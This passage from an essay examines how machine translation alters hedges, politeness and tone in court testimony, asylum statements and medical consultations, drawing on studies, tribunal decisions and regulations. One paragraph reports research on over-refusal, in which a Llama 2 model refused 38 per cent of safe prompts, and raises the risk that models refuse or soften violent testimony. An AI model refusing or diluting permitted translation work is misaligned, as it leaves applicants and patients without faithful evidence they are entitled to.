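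The hedges in Tang's recordings included the Mandarin words for "probably" and "possibly". An interpreter who drops "probably" from "the car was probably blue" has changed the testimony, whatever the effect on the witness's credibility. Dropping a hesitation such as "um" doesn't change the stated facts, but it may remove a sign of doubt that a juror would have noticed. A translation system could always keep hedges, and it could show long pauses and restarts as notes beside the text instead of trying to perform them. One of Tang's participants thought that interpreters should leave emotion out altogether because the court can see the defendant for itself, and compared interpreting to film subtitles, which don't get bigger when a character is angry. That reasoning works for anger, which is visible, but a listener who doesn't know Vietnamese will struggle to tell whether a quiet sentence contained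 the word "possibly".

### With a machine as the interpreter

No experiment published since 2024 appears to have repeated this design with machine translation. The existing evidence comes from human interpreters, mostly working between Spanish and English, and much of it is more than 20 years old. Mock jurors also know that their answers won't send anyone to prison.

A machine translator's use of a synthetic voice or on-screen text might affect listeners regardless of how it words the translation. *Defending Yourself Through Someone Else*, a study that used video-recorded mock testimony, cites earlier research suggesting that simply needing a human interpreter may influence how jurors see a defendant. In the experiment by Hosch and colleagues, however, using an interpreter made no difference to the verdicts overall.

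A test of machine translation would need to use the same original recording throughout, as Berk-Seligson did, and compare the system's usual output with a version that a bilingual expert had checked for added politeness and missing hedges. It should also include listeners who understand the original, to show what impression the witness makes without translation. The results could matter more than those for any one interpreter, because a system that habitually adds "sir" to "No" would do so for every witness in every court that used it, rather than only in the cases one person works on.

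## Asylum claims translated by machine

Many asylum seekers have little evidence beyond their own account and statements from people who knew them. Officials and judges often read or hear that evidence in translation, then decide whether to believe it. Their task is similar to that of the mock jurors who judged a witness more favorably when the interpreter said "sir", except that an asylum seeker's safety may depend on the decision.

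A British case from October 2026 shows how a chatbot can come between a witness and a judge. AA had appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to asylum refusals by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The barrister Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, quotes what the judge wrote about a letter from one of AA's witnesses. ("SOSHD" is the Secretary of State for the Home Department, the minister in charge.)

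### The last sentence of the letter

The witness, YR, said that he and AA had taken part in political activities together in Egypt. His letter certified that AA belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood, which Egypt has banned, and described him as one of its "distinguished" members.

When YR began his evidence, Judge CJ Williams asked him how he had drafted the letter. YR answered that he had written it with someone's help and that his daughter had translated it into English. The judge then noticed a strange sentence at the end, an offer to put the text into "a formal affidavit format", add "notarization language" or use "more neutral wording".

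That looked like a chatbot inviting its user to ask for another version, so the judge asked YR whether he had used ChatGPT or something similar to draft the letter. YR had first said that his daughter translated it. He now said that he had written it himself in Arabic and had ChatGPT translate it, and that his daughter had then compared the English with the Arabic to make sure that the meaning was the same.

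The judge thought it "unfortunate" that the tribunal had to spot the sentence, because AA's own solicitors had filed the letter. The letter also lacked a statement of truth, a signed declaration by the witness that its contents are true.

Mr Lack, for the Home Office, challenged the letter's content, arguing that YR's evidence went further than what AA himself had said about his involvement. He did not argue that the use of ChatGPT to translate the letter made it less reliable, given that a person had also been involved.

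### An offer to change the tone

The leftover sentence proves that ChatGPT offered to change the letter's register, but not that it had already done so. Chatbots often end a reply by offering another version, whatever the first one was like. The phrase "more neutral wording" may suggest that the English was rather partisan, but a letter from a political ally could easily be partisan in Arabic too.

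The sentence also doesn't show that ChatGPT kept to YR's wording, which would depend a lot on his instructions. "Translate this" and "Translate this into a strong letter for an asylum court" could produce quite different letters from the same Arabic, and so could two attempts with the same instruction.

His daughter's check gives some reassurance, since anyone who reads both languages should catch a wrong date or a missing paragraph. But she was checking that the meaning was the same, and a person doing that could easily miss that "he was, I think, a member" had become "he was a member". To catch that, she would have had to look specifically for changes in certainty and tone.

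The Home Office's argument shows why such a change could matter. Suppose that YR's Arabic had called AA "respected", as a courtesy to an old comrade. The English word "distinguished" can suggest seniority. If AA had described himself as an ordinary member, the translation would have created an apparent disagreement between him and his witness about his rank. This example is hypothetical, and YR may well have meant "distinguished". In that case, a translator who toned it down would have hidden from the tribunal a real difference between the two accounts.

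The decision also quotes the word with a misspelling, "distinguiushed". Chatbots seldom misspell common words, so perhaps somebody retyped or edited the English after ChatGPT produced it, though the tribunal could equally have made the error. If somebody did edit the letter, the version YR's daughter checked may not be the one the solicitors filed. The solicitors could have avoided most of these questions by filing the Arabic letter, YR's instruction to ChatGPT and the unedited reply.

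### Why small differences count

An asylum seeker may tell the same story at a first screening, in a long interview, in a written statement and before a judge. Each version can pass through a different interpreter or translation program. Officials compare the versions and treat differences as a reason for doubt.

In August 2026, the First-tier Tribunal dismissed the appeal of a 21-year-old Turkish Kurd who represented himself. He said he had been detained, abducted and pressed to inform on a political party. According to Solicitors Journal's *KS v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the judge held that the inconsistencies in his account were material when taken together and that he hadn't resolved them. Nothing suggests that translation caused them, but the case shows how much an appeal can depend on accumulated discrepancies.

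Under the US REAL ID Act of 2005, a judge may base a credibility finding on an asylum applicant's demeanour and on the consistency between their written and oral statements. An inconsistency can count against the applicant even if it isn't central to the claim.

If a translation app drops a hedge, an applicant's accounts can seem inconsistent. For example, an applicant might say in her own language, "I think they were police," and a careful interpreter would keep "I think" at the interview. If she later dictates a written statement into an app and the English reads, "The police came to my house," an official may reasonably ask why she has become so sure. The facts are much the same in both versions, but she appears either to have learned something new or to have embellished her story.

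An applicant can blame a mistake in her claim on the translation, but the judge may not believe her. Solicitors Journal's *IK v Home Secretary* describes an appeal from August 2026 in which the judge treated "translation issues" with caution because the appellant spoke fluent English. An applicant who speaks no English has a more believable explanation, but is much less likely to discover the mistake before the hearing.

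Too much similarity between applicants' statements can also be a problem. In *Matter of R-K-K-* (2015), the US Board of Immigration Appeals allowed judges to consider striking similarities between statements by different applicants, if the applicant has a chance to explain them. If many applicants use the same chatbot and it turns their stories into the same smooth English, honest applicants may seem to have copied from each other. A close translation would preserve more of the differences between their accounts.

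### The American cases reported in 2023

Translators who had to repair the damage reported most of the best-known examples of machine translation harming asylum seekers. In *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims*, published by the magazine Rest of World, Deck (2023) describes a Pashto speaker who said in interviews that she had gone through an event alone. Her written application suggested that other people were with her, and a US court rejected her claim because of the discrepancy. The translator Uma Mirkhail later found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

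Bhuiyan (2023) reports in the Guardian article *Lost in AI translation* that an applicant called her father *mi jefe*. The software translated this literally as "my boss", but in colloquial Spanish it can also mean "my dad".

The first error is factual, because it changes the number of people present. The second is an error of usage, because the software chose a correct dictionary meaning that didn't suit the way the speaker was talking. This still produced a serious factual error, since abuse by a father and abuse by an employer can be quite different asylum claims.

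Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, gathered more examples from Respond Crisis Translation, a collective that had translated over 13,000 asylum applications. The errors included names translated as months of the year, wrong time frames and mixed-up pronouns. One of the collective's translators estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40 per cent of the Afghan cases he had worked on.

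The article's most detailed case is that of "Carlos", a Brazilian who can't read or write and who spent six months in immigration detention in California. He filled in his asylum papers by speaking into a tablet connected to a translation app. The translation had the wrong names for his city and state and reversed some sentences, and he couldn't check it himself in either language. His translator, Samara Zuza, thinks these mistakes led to the rejection of his first attempts to get out of detention.

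These reports are good evidence that such errors occur, but poor evidence of how often. Translators who repair bad translations see more of them than other people do, and the 40 per cent figure is one person's estimate. It is also hard to know whether an application would have succeeded with a better translation. Most of the errors are mistakes that a test of literal accuracy should catch, and none is mainly about politeness.

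The technology has also changed a great deal since these cases, which both predate ChatGPT. Carlos left detention in May 2020, and Mirkhail saw the changed pronouns the same year. A language model from late 2026 that reads a whole statement about a violent household has plenty of clues that *mi jefe* refers to a father, but an app that receives one sentence at a time may still have none. Older systems had more trouble with languages that have less digital text, such as Pashto and Haitian Creole, and an improvement in Spanish doesn't guarantee the same improvement in those.

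Better translations may make the remaining errors harder to notice. Something had obviously gone wrong with Carlos's form, but the solicitors who filed YR's letter apparently suspected nothing. A judge discovered ChatGPT's role in the letter only because somebody had forgotten to delete the last line.

### Threats and insults as evidence

Polite translation is especially risky when an asylum seeker is quoting a persecutor. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, the persecution someone fears must be connected to race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. If a gang beats a man while shouting a slur for his ethnic group, the slur is evidence of why they chose him. Translating the slur as "they used offensive language" removes that evidence and makes the attack look like an ordinary crime.

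A translation also needs to preserve the force of a threat. "They warned me to leave" could pass as a reasonable summary of "Leave by Friday or we will burn the house with your children in it", but it omits the deadline, the condition and the specific harm.

A model can fail here by refusing to translate the passage or by translating it into something milder. If it refuses, the applicant knows and can look for another translation, which is a nuisance for someone with a deadline but doesn't put false words in front of a judge. The applicant may never learn that a softened translation left anything out.

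Older chatbots refused too much. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024) gave models 250 safe prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. One version of Llama 2 refused 38 per cent of them outright. These weren't translation tasks, and the model dates from 2023, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a current model would refuse to translate a death threat. But the result shows that a model can react to a violent word regardless of how the user is using it.

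Developers of dedicated translation systems have worried more about the opposite mistake, adding abuse to an innocent sentence. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2023) translated a large set of English sentences into 164 languages and found added toxicity in up to 5 per cent of them, depending on the language. This mistake would also be seriously damaging in an asylum statement, since it could attribute a slur to someone who never used one.

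A method for preventing translation systems from adding toxic words could cause the softening that asylum seekers need to avoid. MinTox, which Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2023) describe in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, checks the translation for toxic words. If it finds some but detects none in the original, it makes the system translate again without them. This works well when the detector recognises abuse in both languages. But if it misses a regional slur in the original, it could treat a correct translation of that slur as an error and remove it. The paper doesn't report this happening to asylum testimony, but the design makes it possible, and the risk would be greatest for slurs that the detector's makers didn't know.

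General language models might soften threats for a different reason, the tactful habits that Zhao and Hawkins saw in the models' feedback. The four-language interpreting benchmark can't show whether they do, because Haznitrama and Oh removed offensive material before they began. There appears to be no published test of whether the models on sale in late 2026 weaken threats in asylum testimony. A useful test would have models translate real threats from several languages and bilingual readers check whether the translations kept the slur, the target, the promised harm and any condition.

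Such a test should include veiled threats. "Take good care of your daughters" can be kind advice from a neighbour but a threat from a militia commander. A system that translated it as "We will hurt your daughters" would make the evidence stronger than what the applicant heard. The translation should stay literal, and the applicant can explain who said the words and why they were frightening.

Courts also have reason to worry about exaggeration. Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, describe an English criminal case, *R v Gibson*, in which a police officer gave a victim's interview transcript to Microsoft Copilot. The officer asked for the "most impactful" statement possible, one that would make a judge weep and bring the highest sentence. The resulting statement drew on what the victim had said in the interview. Copilot was drafting rather than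 translating, but an asylum applicant who asks a chatbot to translate a statement "so that the judge understands how serious this is" gives nearly the same instruction, probably without seeing anything wrong with it.

### What the rules require

Judge Williams criticised the solicitors' checking and the missing statement of truth, but didn't suggest that YR should never have used ChatGPT. The tribunal's procedure rules require an English translation of documents in other languages, but don't specify how far a machine may be used to produce it.

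Lawyers face an additional restriction. In the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), a decision mostly about invented legal citations, the judges also warned against uploading client material to tools such as ChatGPT. According to EIN, an immigration law information service, they said that this puts the material in the public domain, breaches confidentiality and waives legal privilege. They called such tools "open-source", which ChatGPT isn't, but a solicitor who pastes a client's statement into a public chatbot to translate it is still taking a serious risk. The judges addressed the warning to representatives, so it doesn't obviously cover a witness like YR, though his letter was sensitive too, since it named another man as a member of a banned organisation.

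British judges are also becoming more suspicious of AI in general. Rose (2026), in *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns*, reports the Upper Tribunal's concern that AI-generated documents could threaten the integrity of the appeal system. A judge who sees traces of a chatbot in an honest translation may therefore wonder whether the chatbot wrote the evidence too. The first thing Judge Williams asked YR about ChatGPT was whether he had used it to draft the letter.

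In US immigration courts, federal regulations require every translated document to come with a signed certificate stating that the translator is competent and that the translation is true and accurate to the best of their abilities. Software can't sign this certificate, but a bilingual person who has checked the software's output presumably can. The certificate doesn't have to mention tone, so someone could sign it in good faith even if the translation left out a hedge such as "I think".

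It is less clear how much US officials use machine translation themselves. Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a think tank, told Context in 2023 that a lack of transparency made it hard to know. But in 2019, the news organisation ProPublica found that officials had instructions to run refugees' social media posts through Google Translate when vetting them. Such posts are full of jokes, slang and sarcasm, so they are poorly suited to a system that translates one line at a time.

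The European Union has rules for both the interview and the software. Its Asylum Procedures Regulation, which has applied since June 2026, requires authorities to make an audio recording of the applicant's personal interview. If people later dispute whether the applicant said "perhaps", they can listen to the original words, which they could not do if only the English version survived.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that help authorities examine asylum applications, including by assessing the reliability of evidence, as high-risk. But it makes an exception for preparatory tasks because they are thought to pose very little risk to the assessment that follows, and its preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example. The exception is much harder to defend for a personal statement than for a birth certificate, because an official who judges credibility from the wording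 is partly judging the translation.

The wording can change again after translation. The Home Office now uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to summarise asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide claims. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by the Open Rights Group, which campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, says that all asylum caseworkers have had the tool since April 2026 and that the Home Office doesn't tell claimants when they use it. In the Home Office's own pilot, 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the Home Office later checked 203 summaries and 45 failed. Even an accurate summary will usually leave out the hesitations, repetitions and hedges that an interpreter took care to keep. For example, "I think they were police, but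 it was dark" can become "The claimant reports a police raid". Claimants may correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary.

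## Medical consultations through AI interpreters

A patient needs to know how sure the doctor is. Doctors hedge because early evidence seldom settles a diagnosis and because they don't want to frighten people unnecessarily. One word, such as "might", often serves both purposes. If a translation drops that word, the patient may choose a treatment believing the diagnosis is more certain than it is.

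### A scan that might be serious

Suppose a doctor tells a Spanish-speaking patient, "The scan shows something that might be serious." She thinks the chance of cancer is about one in five and wants to do a biopsy next week. The patient has a ticket for a six-week visit to his daughter.

| What the patient hears | What he may conclude | What he may do |
|---|---|---|
| "It might be serious" (close rendering) | Nobody knows yet, but it could be bad | Ask how likely that is, then weigh the biopsy against the trip |
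| "It is serious" (hedge deleted) | The doctor has a diagnosis | Cancel the trip in a panic, or refuse the biopsy because he sees no point in confirming the worst |
| "It is probably serious" (claim strengthened) | He is more likely ill than not | Accept a riskier procedure than a one-in-five chance would justify |
| "It might just possibly be serious, but it's hard to say" (hedge strengthened) | The doctor is being overcautious | Ask to wait and see |
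| "There is a small irregularity" (euphemism) | This is routine | Fly, and have the biopsy in six weeks |

Softening a doctor's warning about possible cancer changes how likely cancer seems, whereas softening an office email usually leaves the deadline unchanged. The translator therefore can't treat the doctor's hedge as mere politeness. A patient who agrees to wait six weeks after hearing "irregularity" instead of "possible cancer" has made that choice without being told he might have cancer.

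Spanish has a close rendering of "it might be serious", *podría ser grave*, but "might" is vague in English too, and one patient may take it to mean one chance in ten and another one in two. The doctor can help by stating the odds and expressing sympathy in separate sentences before the software translates anything: "We don't know yet what this is. In about one in five people with a scan like yours, it is cancer. I'm sorry, I know that's hard to hear." Even if the translated apology sounds a little stiff, the patient still hears the odds. If the software flags the hedge, the flag would be more useful to the doctor than to the patient, since she knows the odds and can restate them.

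In the viewpoint article *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, Lopez Vera (2026) warns that AI interpreting can make cautious advice sound definitive and urgent guidance sound optional. She argues that both errors threaten informed consent. In her example, a patient describes chest tightness with an idiom, the software produces "discomfort" instead of "pressure", and the clinician puts off further tests.

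The example is hypothetical and the article has no data, so it identifies a danger without showing how common it is. Her complaint that most systems translate word for word fits older software better than the language models of late 2026, but her main conclusion doesn't depend on that complaint. She thinks AI can supplement professional interpreters under supervision, but that routinely replacing them with it would give patients who don't speak English a lower standard of care.

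### LingualAI against certified interpreters

LingualAI is an app from UTHealth Houston, a university health centre in Texas. It turns speech into text, refines the text using the earlier dialogue and a medical vocabulary, translates it and reads the translation aloud in a synthetic voice. *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared the app with certified medical interpreters.

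Native speakers recorded three scripted consultations, with 18 English lines for the clinician and 15 Spanish lines for the patient. The app and two interpreters translated every line. Nine bilingual clinicians then heard each original line, followed by an AI translation and a human translation, both unlabeled, and scored each translation from 1 to 5 on twelve scales.

The researchers tested whether LingualAI was "non-inferior" to the interpreters, meaning not worse by more than a margin they had set in advance at 0.30 points. LingualAI would count as non-inferior on a given scale if the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap was below that margin.

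| Scale | Interpreters | LingualAI | Upper end of the gap | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 4.81 | 4.75 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Meaning | 4.82 | 4.70 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Completeness | 4.87 | 4.73 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Cultural fit | 4.89 | 4.49 | 0.64 | No |
| Intonation and tone of voice | 4.89 | 4.30 | 0.81 | No |
| Fluency | 4.86 | 3.72 | 1.49 | No |
| Confidence for clinical use | 4.82 | 4.22 | 0.84 | No |

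LingualAI also failed on the other five scales: clarity, pacing, grammar, vocabulary and overall quality. The results broadly resemble those of the four-language benchmark, where translations also preserved facts better than manner. But manner covers different things in the two studies, because the benchmark tested written text and much of LingualAI's trouble was its voice. In one line, the doctor reassures a patient after surgery: "That's expected. The swelling should go down over the next few weeks." The app got the meaning right but spoke in a rigid, mechanical rhythm.

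The study's *Rating Instrument* had no separate scale for courtesy. For tone, raters judged whether the voice suited "a professional clinical setting", not whether it matched the speaker's. A system that read out a terrified patient's words in a calm, professional voice could have earned full marks for tone. For cultural fit, they judged whether the translation had adapted idioms, cultural references and phrasing appropriately for the patient's background.

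It is unclear what the gap in cultural fit consists of. The scripts contain few idioms and hardly any cultural references, and the gap is about as large on patients' lines as on clinicians' lines. *Stratified Results for Clinician and Patient Statements* gives scores of 4.95 for the interpreters and 4.58 for the app on patients' lines, and 4.84 and 4.42 on clinicians' lines. Perhaps the raters heard a robotic voice and marked the app down on everything to do with human contact.

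The raters had a good chance of recognising the AI translation, because the questionnaire told them that one translation in each pair came from AI, and only one had a synthetic voice. Singh and colleagues note that any resulting bias would probably lower the app's scores, which makes its good scores for meaning more believable and its poor scores for culture less so. The raters agreed only modestly with each other, reaching 0.41 for terminology and 0.25 for cultural fit on a measure similar to Cohen's kappa. Only four of the nine raters completed the third scenario.

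The result for meaning also needs some caution. When the researchers tightened the margin to 0.20 and used only the first two scenarios, the app still passed only on terminology. An average over 33 lines can also hide a dangerous mistake. If a system translated 32 lines perfectly and every rater gave the remaining line 1 instead of 5, its average would fall by 4 ÷ 33, or 0.12 points. That is about the size of the gap the study found for meaning, and well inside the margin. Nothing suggests that LingualAI made such a mistake, but a system that did could still pass this kind of test.

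### "I think so," says the patient

The paper describes its scenarios as ear, nose and throat consultations, but in *Scenarios 1-3 used for validation of LingualAI*, only the first, a check-up after sinus surgery, fits that description. The second is a review of a diabetic patient's medication, and the third is an emergency visit for chest pain.

The scripts do contain hedges. The emergency doctor says, "This could be a heart issue." In the medication review, the doctor asks whether the patient is still taking all his prescribed medicines, and he answers *Creo que sí*, "I think so". The doctor then goes through the list and learns that the patient stopped taking his diabetes drug, metformin, two weeks ago because it made him dizzy. If a system had translated his answer as a plain "Yes", the doctor would have lost the best reason to check.

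In the study, though, the doctor would have checked anyway, because the next line was already in the script. The main limitation of scripted lines is that they can't show anyone misunderstanding, asking again or acting on a wrong answer. The paper also reports scores by scale and by speaker, not line by line, so readers can't tell whether LingualAI kept "I think" and "could be".

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their recordings had no interruptions, background noise or real emotion. The scripts include no consent discussion, and no patients rated the results. LingualAI took an average of 9.7 seconds to deliver each translation, which the researchers say falls within a typical pause in conversation. But that would be a long silence after a question like "Is it my heart?", and a frightened patient might think it meant something.

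### Doctors who say "um"

Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, took 14 passages of doctors' speech from real outpatient consultations, keeping the fillers, hedges and unfinished thoughts. The passages averaged 78.5 words. In early 2026, an investigator read each passage aloud in English to Google Translate's voice mode, which translated it into six languages. Trained interpreters translated the original recordings. Professional translators then translated all the results back into English, and a clinician who didn't know which translations came from the app judged whether any errors mattered medically.

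| Target language | Clinically wrong, Google Translate | Clinically wrong, interpreters |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Vietnamese | 2 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Amharic | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Arabic | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Swahili | 7 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Burmese | 8 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| All six | 33.3% | 4.8% |

Most published examples are failures of literal accuracy. An instruction that applied "every morning even if you don't have a headache" was translated as "If you don't have a headache every morning." A doctor's explanation of autoimmune disease, in which the body attacks itself, became something about "self-prevention".

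In another example, the doctor says that the trouble "could be ah a cyst", which became "It might be a swelling" when the translation was put back into English. This is only one sentence, but it illustrates how a translation can keep the doctor's hedge while changing the possible diagnosis. Feinberg and colleagues didn't count lost hedges separately, and their method would make this difficult because the translator who put the text back into English could have dropped or restored a hedge.

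The rates are approximate. The clinician was supposed to judge only passages that the researchers had already marked as at least partly wrong, yet the results list four Burmese passages as linguistically wrong and eight as clinically wrong. Each language had only one interpreter, so the Amharic figures may reflect that person more than interpreting in general. A doctor using an app would probably also speak in bursts shorter than 78 words. Even so, the Spanish and Burmese results differ so much that a good result in Spanish is poor evidence for a clinic whose patients speak another language.

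Staff may not notice when a consultation through an AI interpreter goes wrong. Feinberg and colleagues cite research on live consultations through voice translation in which health professionals reported achieving their goals more than 80 per cent of the time but being satisfied with the quality of communication only 54 per cent of the time.

### A little pain and a polite yes

Doctors can soften bad news with a word like "might". Patients hedge too, but sometimes this hides bad news from the doctor. In the chest-pain script, the patient says his left arm feels *un poco entumecido* ("a little numb"). He may mean that the numbness is slight, or he may not want to make a fuss.

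Neither an interpreter nor software can tell from the words alone whether a patient who says "a little" is playing down a symptom. If a system drops "a little" because it has learned that people from the patient's country tend to do this, it will exaggerate the symptoms of those who meant it. Keeping the words may lead the doctor to underestimate the problem, but the doctor then has the patient's own description and can ask about it. Asking "Can you hold a cup?" is a better way to find out how serious the problem is than adjusting the translation. Similarly, a nurse who hears "It bothers me a bit" after an operation can ask the patient to rate the pain from 0 to 10 and whether they slept.

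Medical consultations are an everyday use of translation software. *Machine translation at the hospital* (Valdez, van Heeswijk and Warren, 2025) reviews an Australian hospital study in which staff used three translation apps with older patients, mainly to assess pain and help with daily activities.

Agreement is harder to interpret than pain because there is no scale for it. The Japanese *hai* is usually translated as "yes", but listeners also say it to show that they are paying attention. A patient who says it after each sentence about the risks of an operation may only be listening politely. Someone brought up to defer to doctors may also answer "yes" to "Do you understand?" because "no" would suggest that the doctor had explained badly, which could make the doctor lose face.

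The metformin patient is a milder example. The doctor tells him to restart the drug at a lower dose, and he replies *Está bien*, "All right". He has already stopped taking it once without telling anyone. He may be agreeing, or politely ending the subject. A close translation is right in either case. Translating his reply as "I agree to restart the treatment" would put a commitment in the medical record that he never made. A system designed to detect politeness could also make the opposite error and report a reluctance he doesn't feel.

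Doctors can use a method called teach-back, asking patients to explain in their own words what will happen and what could go wrong, so that they don't have to guess what "yes" means. Feinberg and colleagues recommend encouraging it even when a professional interpreter is present. Teach-back tests understanding better than willingness, so a doctor seeking consent would still need to ask something like "What would make you decide against this?" Both questions produce longer answers, which give the software more context and the doctor more chances to catch a mistake.

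No published test appears to count how often AI interpreters strengthen a patient's understated description of a symptom or turn a courteous "yes" into consent. A good test would give people playing patients private instructions about what they mean, let the doctor respond freely, and compare the doctor's notes with those instructions.

### Which conversations patients would give to a machine

Doctors rated LingualAI, but patients have the most at stake in a medical translation. Mass General Brigham's *Artificial Intelligence for Language Access in Surgical Care* (2026) summarises a study in *NEJM Catalyst* of 23 Spanish-speaking surgical patients. The patients completed surveys on subjects such as digital health literacy, then watched two simulated postoperative conversations, one with an AI interpreter and the other with a human interpreter on a video link. The researchers interviewed them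 about both.

Patients' preference between AI and the human interpreter depended on the conversation. They liked AI for routine, urgent or unemotional matters, valuing its speed, convenience and privacy and the chance to communicate directly. They preferred the human interpreter for emotional, complex or high-stakes conversations because of the interpreter's empathy and cultural understanding. They worried that AI would miss dialects and emotional nuance, but also that a video interpreter might cause delays or fail to convey the message faithfully.

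Their mention of privacy complicates the idea that sensitive subjects always need a human interpreter. A patient may find it easier to tell a doctor about incontinence when a machine is interpreting than when a stranger is. But a machine that sends recordings to an outside company offers a different, weaker kind of privacy, and Lopez Vera sees this as a serious risk to confidentiality.

The study included only 23 patients, all from one health system, so it doesn't show how common these preferences are. The patients were also watching other people's conversations, and their preferences might change if the news were about their own tumour. Nor do their preferences show which interpreter was more accurate.

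Hospital staff surveyed by Valdez and colleagues made a similar distinction. They mostly used translation software for routine care and considered it unsuitable for complex conversations. The survey covered 84 doctors, nurses and other professionals at Leiden's university hospital in the Netherlands between November 2024 and March 2025. All had treated patients who didn't understand Dutch, and about a third met such language barriers at least two or three times a week. All sometimes used a shared language such as English, and many also relied on relatives, professional interpreters, translation software or chatbots. The hospital had no policy on any of these methods, so each member of staff had to decide what counted as routine care.

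Singh and colleagues propose making that decision part of the system. In their plan, LingualAI would handle routine instructions while a certified interpreter could watch and correct the exchange. The interpreter would take over for high-stakes decisions, emotional conversations, ambiguous terms and low-confidence translations, or whenever somebody asked. They estimate that ten minutes of LingualAI costs 3 to 4 cents, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 for an interpreter by phone or video, though keeping an interpreter on watch would reduce the saving.

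The weak point is the handover from the AI to a human interpreter. The medication review looked routine until the patient admitted he had stopped his diabetes drug. A patient who says "yes" out of deference is also unlikely to interrupt a doctor to ask for a different interpreter. It would be safer to book a human interpreter in advance for any appointment where the doctor expects to give a diagnosis or seek consent, and to treat the automatic triggers as a backup.

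### Letters and summaries to take home

Patients can reread a written translation and show it to relatives, but nobody is there to correct the impression it gives. In a pilot study published in April 2026, *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, Li, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Google Translate, Microsoft Bing Translator and DeepL translate two fictitious palliative-care documents from English into Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese (DeepL did not offer Vietnamese). One was a plain summary for a patient with dementia, and the other was a technical letter between doctors about a patient with advanced leukaemia.

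The dedicated translation tools generally scored higher than the language models on BLEU and chrF. The language models had some advantage in Chinese and Vietnamese on METEOR, a metric that gives more credit for similar meaning. The professional Arabic translation used for comparison had begun as an AI draft, which could favour systems that write like the one that produced the draft.

None of this shows whether a family would find the summary clear, kind or frightening. Palliative care uses many phrases that are both gentle and informative, such as "we will focus on keeping her comfortable", and a shared-word score gives no special weight to whether the family will understand that treatment to cure the illness has stopped. Li and colleagues present their work as a feasibility study and call for better measures. They told the language models to translate the document and "make sure no information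 is lost", much as a patient might, but didn't mention tone or certainty.

Public Health Post's *When AI Translations Fall Short* describes a study by Melissa Martos and colleagues at Seattle Children's Hospital, in which professional interpreters rated AI and human translations of real discharge instructions. They scored fluency, accuracy, the likely harm from errors, and how well each translation conveyed the original meaning and tone. The AI translations did about as well as the professional ones in Spanish, but worse in Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. Because meaning and tone shared a score, an accurate translation with a cold tone could get the same score as a warm one that got the meaning wrong.

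### The American rule on human review

In the United States, hospitals that receive federal health funding can't simply hand out an unchecked machine translation of an important document. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health care, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set out the duties toward patients with limited English in HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024). The text in force on 20 July 2026, in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation in any of these cases:

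- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains "complex, non-literal or technical language".

The word "non-literal" means the rule covers at least some indirect wording. A letter saying that a scan shows something that might be serious would need review in any case, because accuracy is essential. The rule doesn't require the reviewer to check tone or hedges, but it does require language help to be accurate and to protect the patient's "independent decision-making ability". A reviewer who let "might be serious" become "a small irregularity" would meet neither requirement.

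Speech and text come under different requirements. HHS describes machine translation as text-based, according to Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements*. When a patient needs spoken interpreting, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter, though the patient may decline. The rule has no provision for using software instead and having someone review its output later. Singh and colleagues, who are promoting an app, read the rules similarly. They write that AI generally can't be the only means of giving these patients access, and that consent, treatment decisions and discharge planning typically require a certified human.

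Recent legal changes have left this part of the rule in place. A federal court in Mississippi struck down 2024 provisions on gender identity in October 2025, and HHS announced in June 2026 that it wouldn't enforce them (LeadingAge, *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*). An executive order in March 2025 made English the country's official language and revoked an older order on language access, but the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, responded that language access was still the law.

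A new HHS rule could also weaken protection. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports that HHS will no longer use disparate impact, the unequal effect of a policy that looks neutral, to establish discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Title VI forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. A hospital's policy of giving everyone the same app would have an unequal effect if the app worked well in Spanish but poorly in Burmese. The duties to offer an interpreter and to have important machine translations reviewed are separate, specific requirements under Section 1557.

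The rule does let an unqualified adult interpret in an emergency, if someone's safety is in imminent danger and no qualified interpreter is immediately available, but only while staff find one. The qualified interpreter must then confirm or add to what the adult conveyed. The exception doesn't mention software, although a doctor treating a patient with chest pain at three in the morning may have nothing else. A hospital that uses an app then would do well to follow the same procedure and have the interpreter go back over both the doctor's "could be" and the patient's "a little".

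## Diplomacy and negotiation: the 1969 textile talks and the 2001 letter to China

A doctor who says "might" usually wants the patient to understand the odds, so a translation that obscures them has failed. Diplomats, however, are sometimes ambiguous on purpose. Two governments may spend days agreeing on a sentence that each can interpret differently, and a translator who makes it clearer can undo their work.

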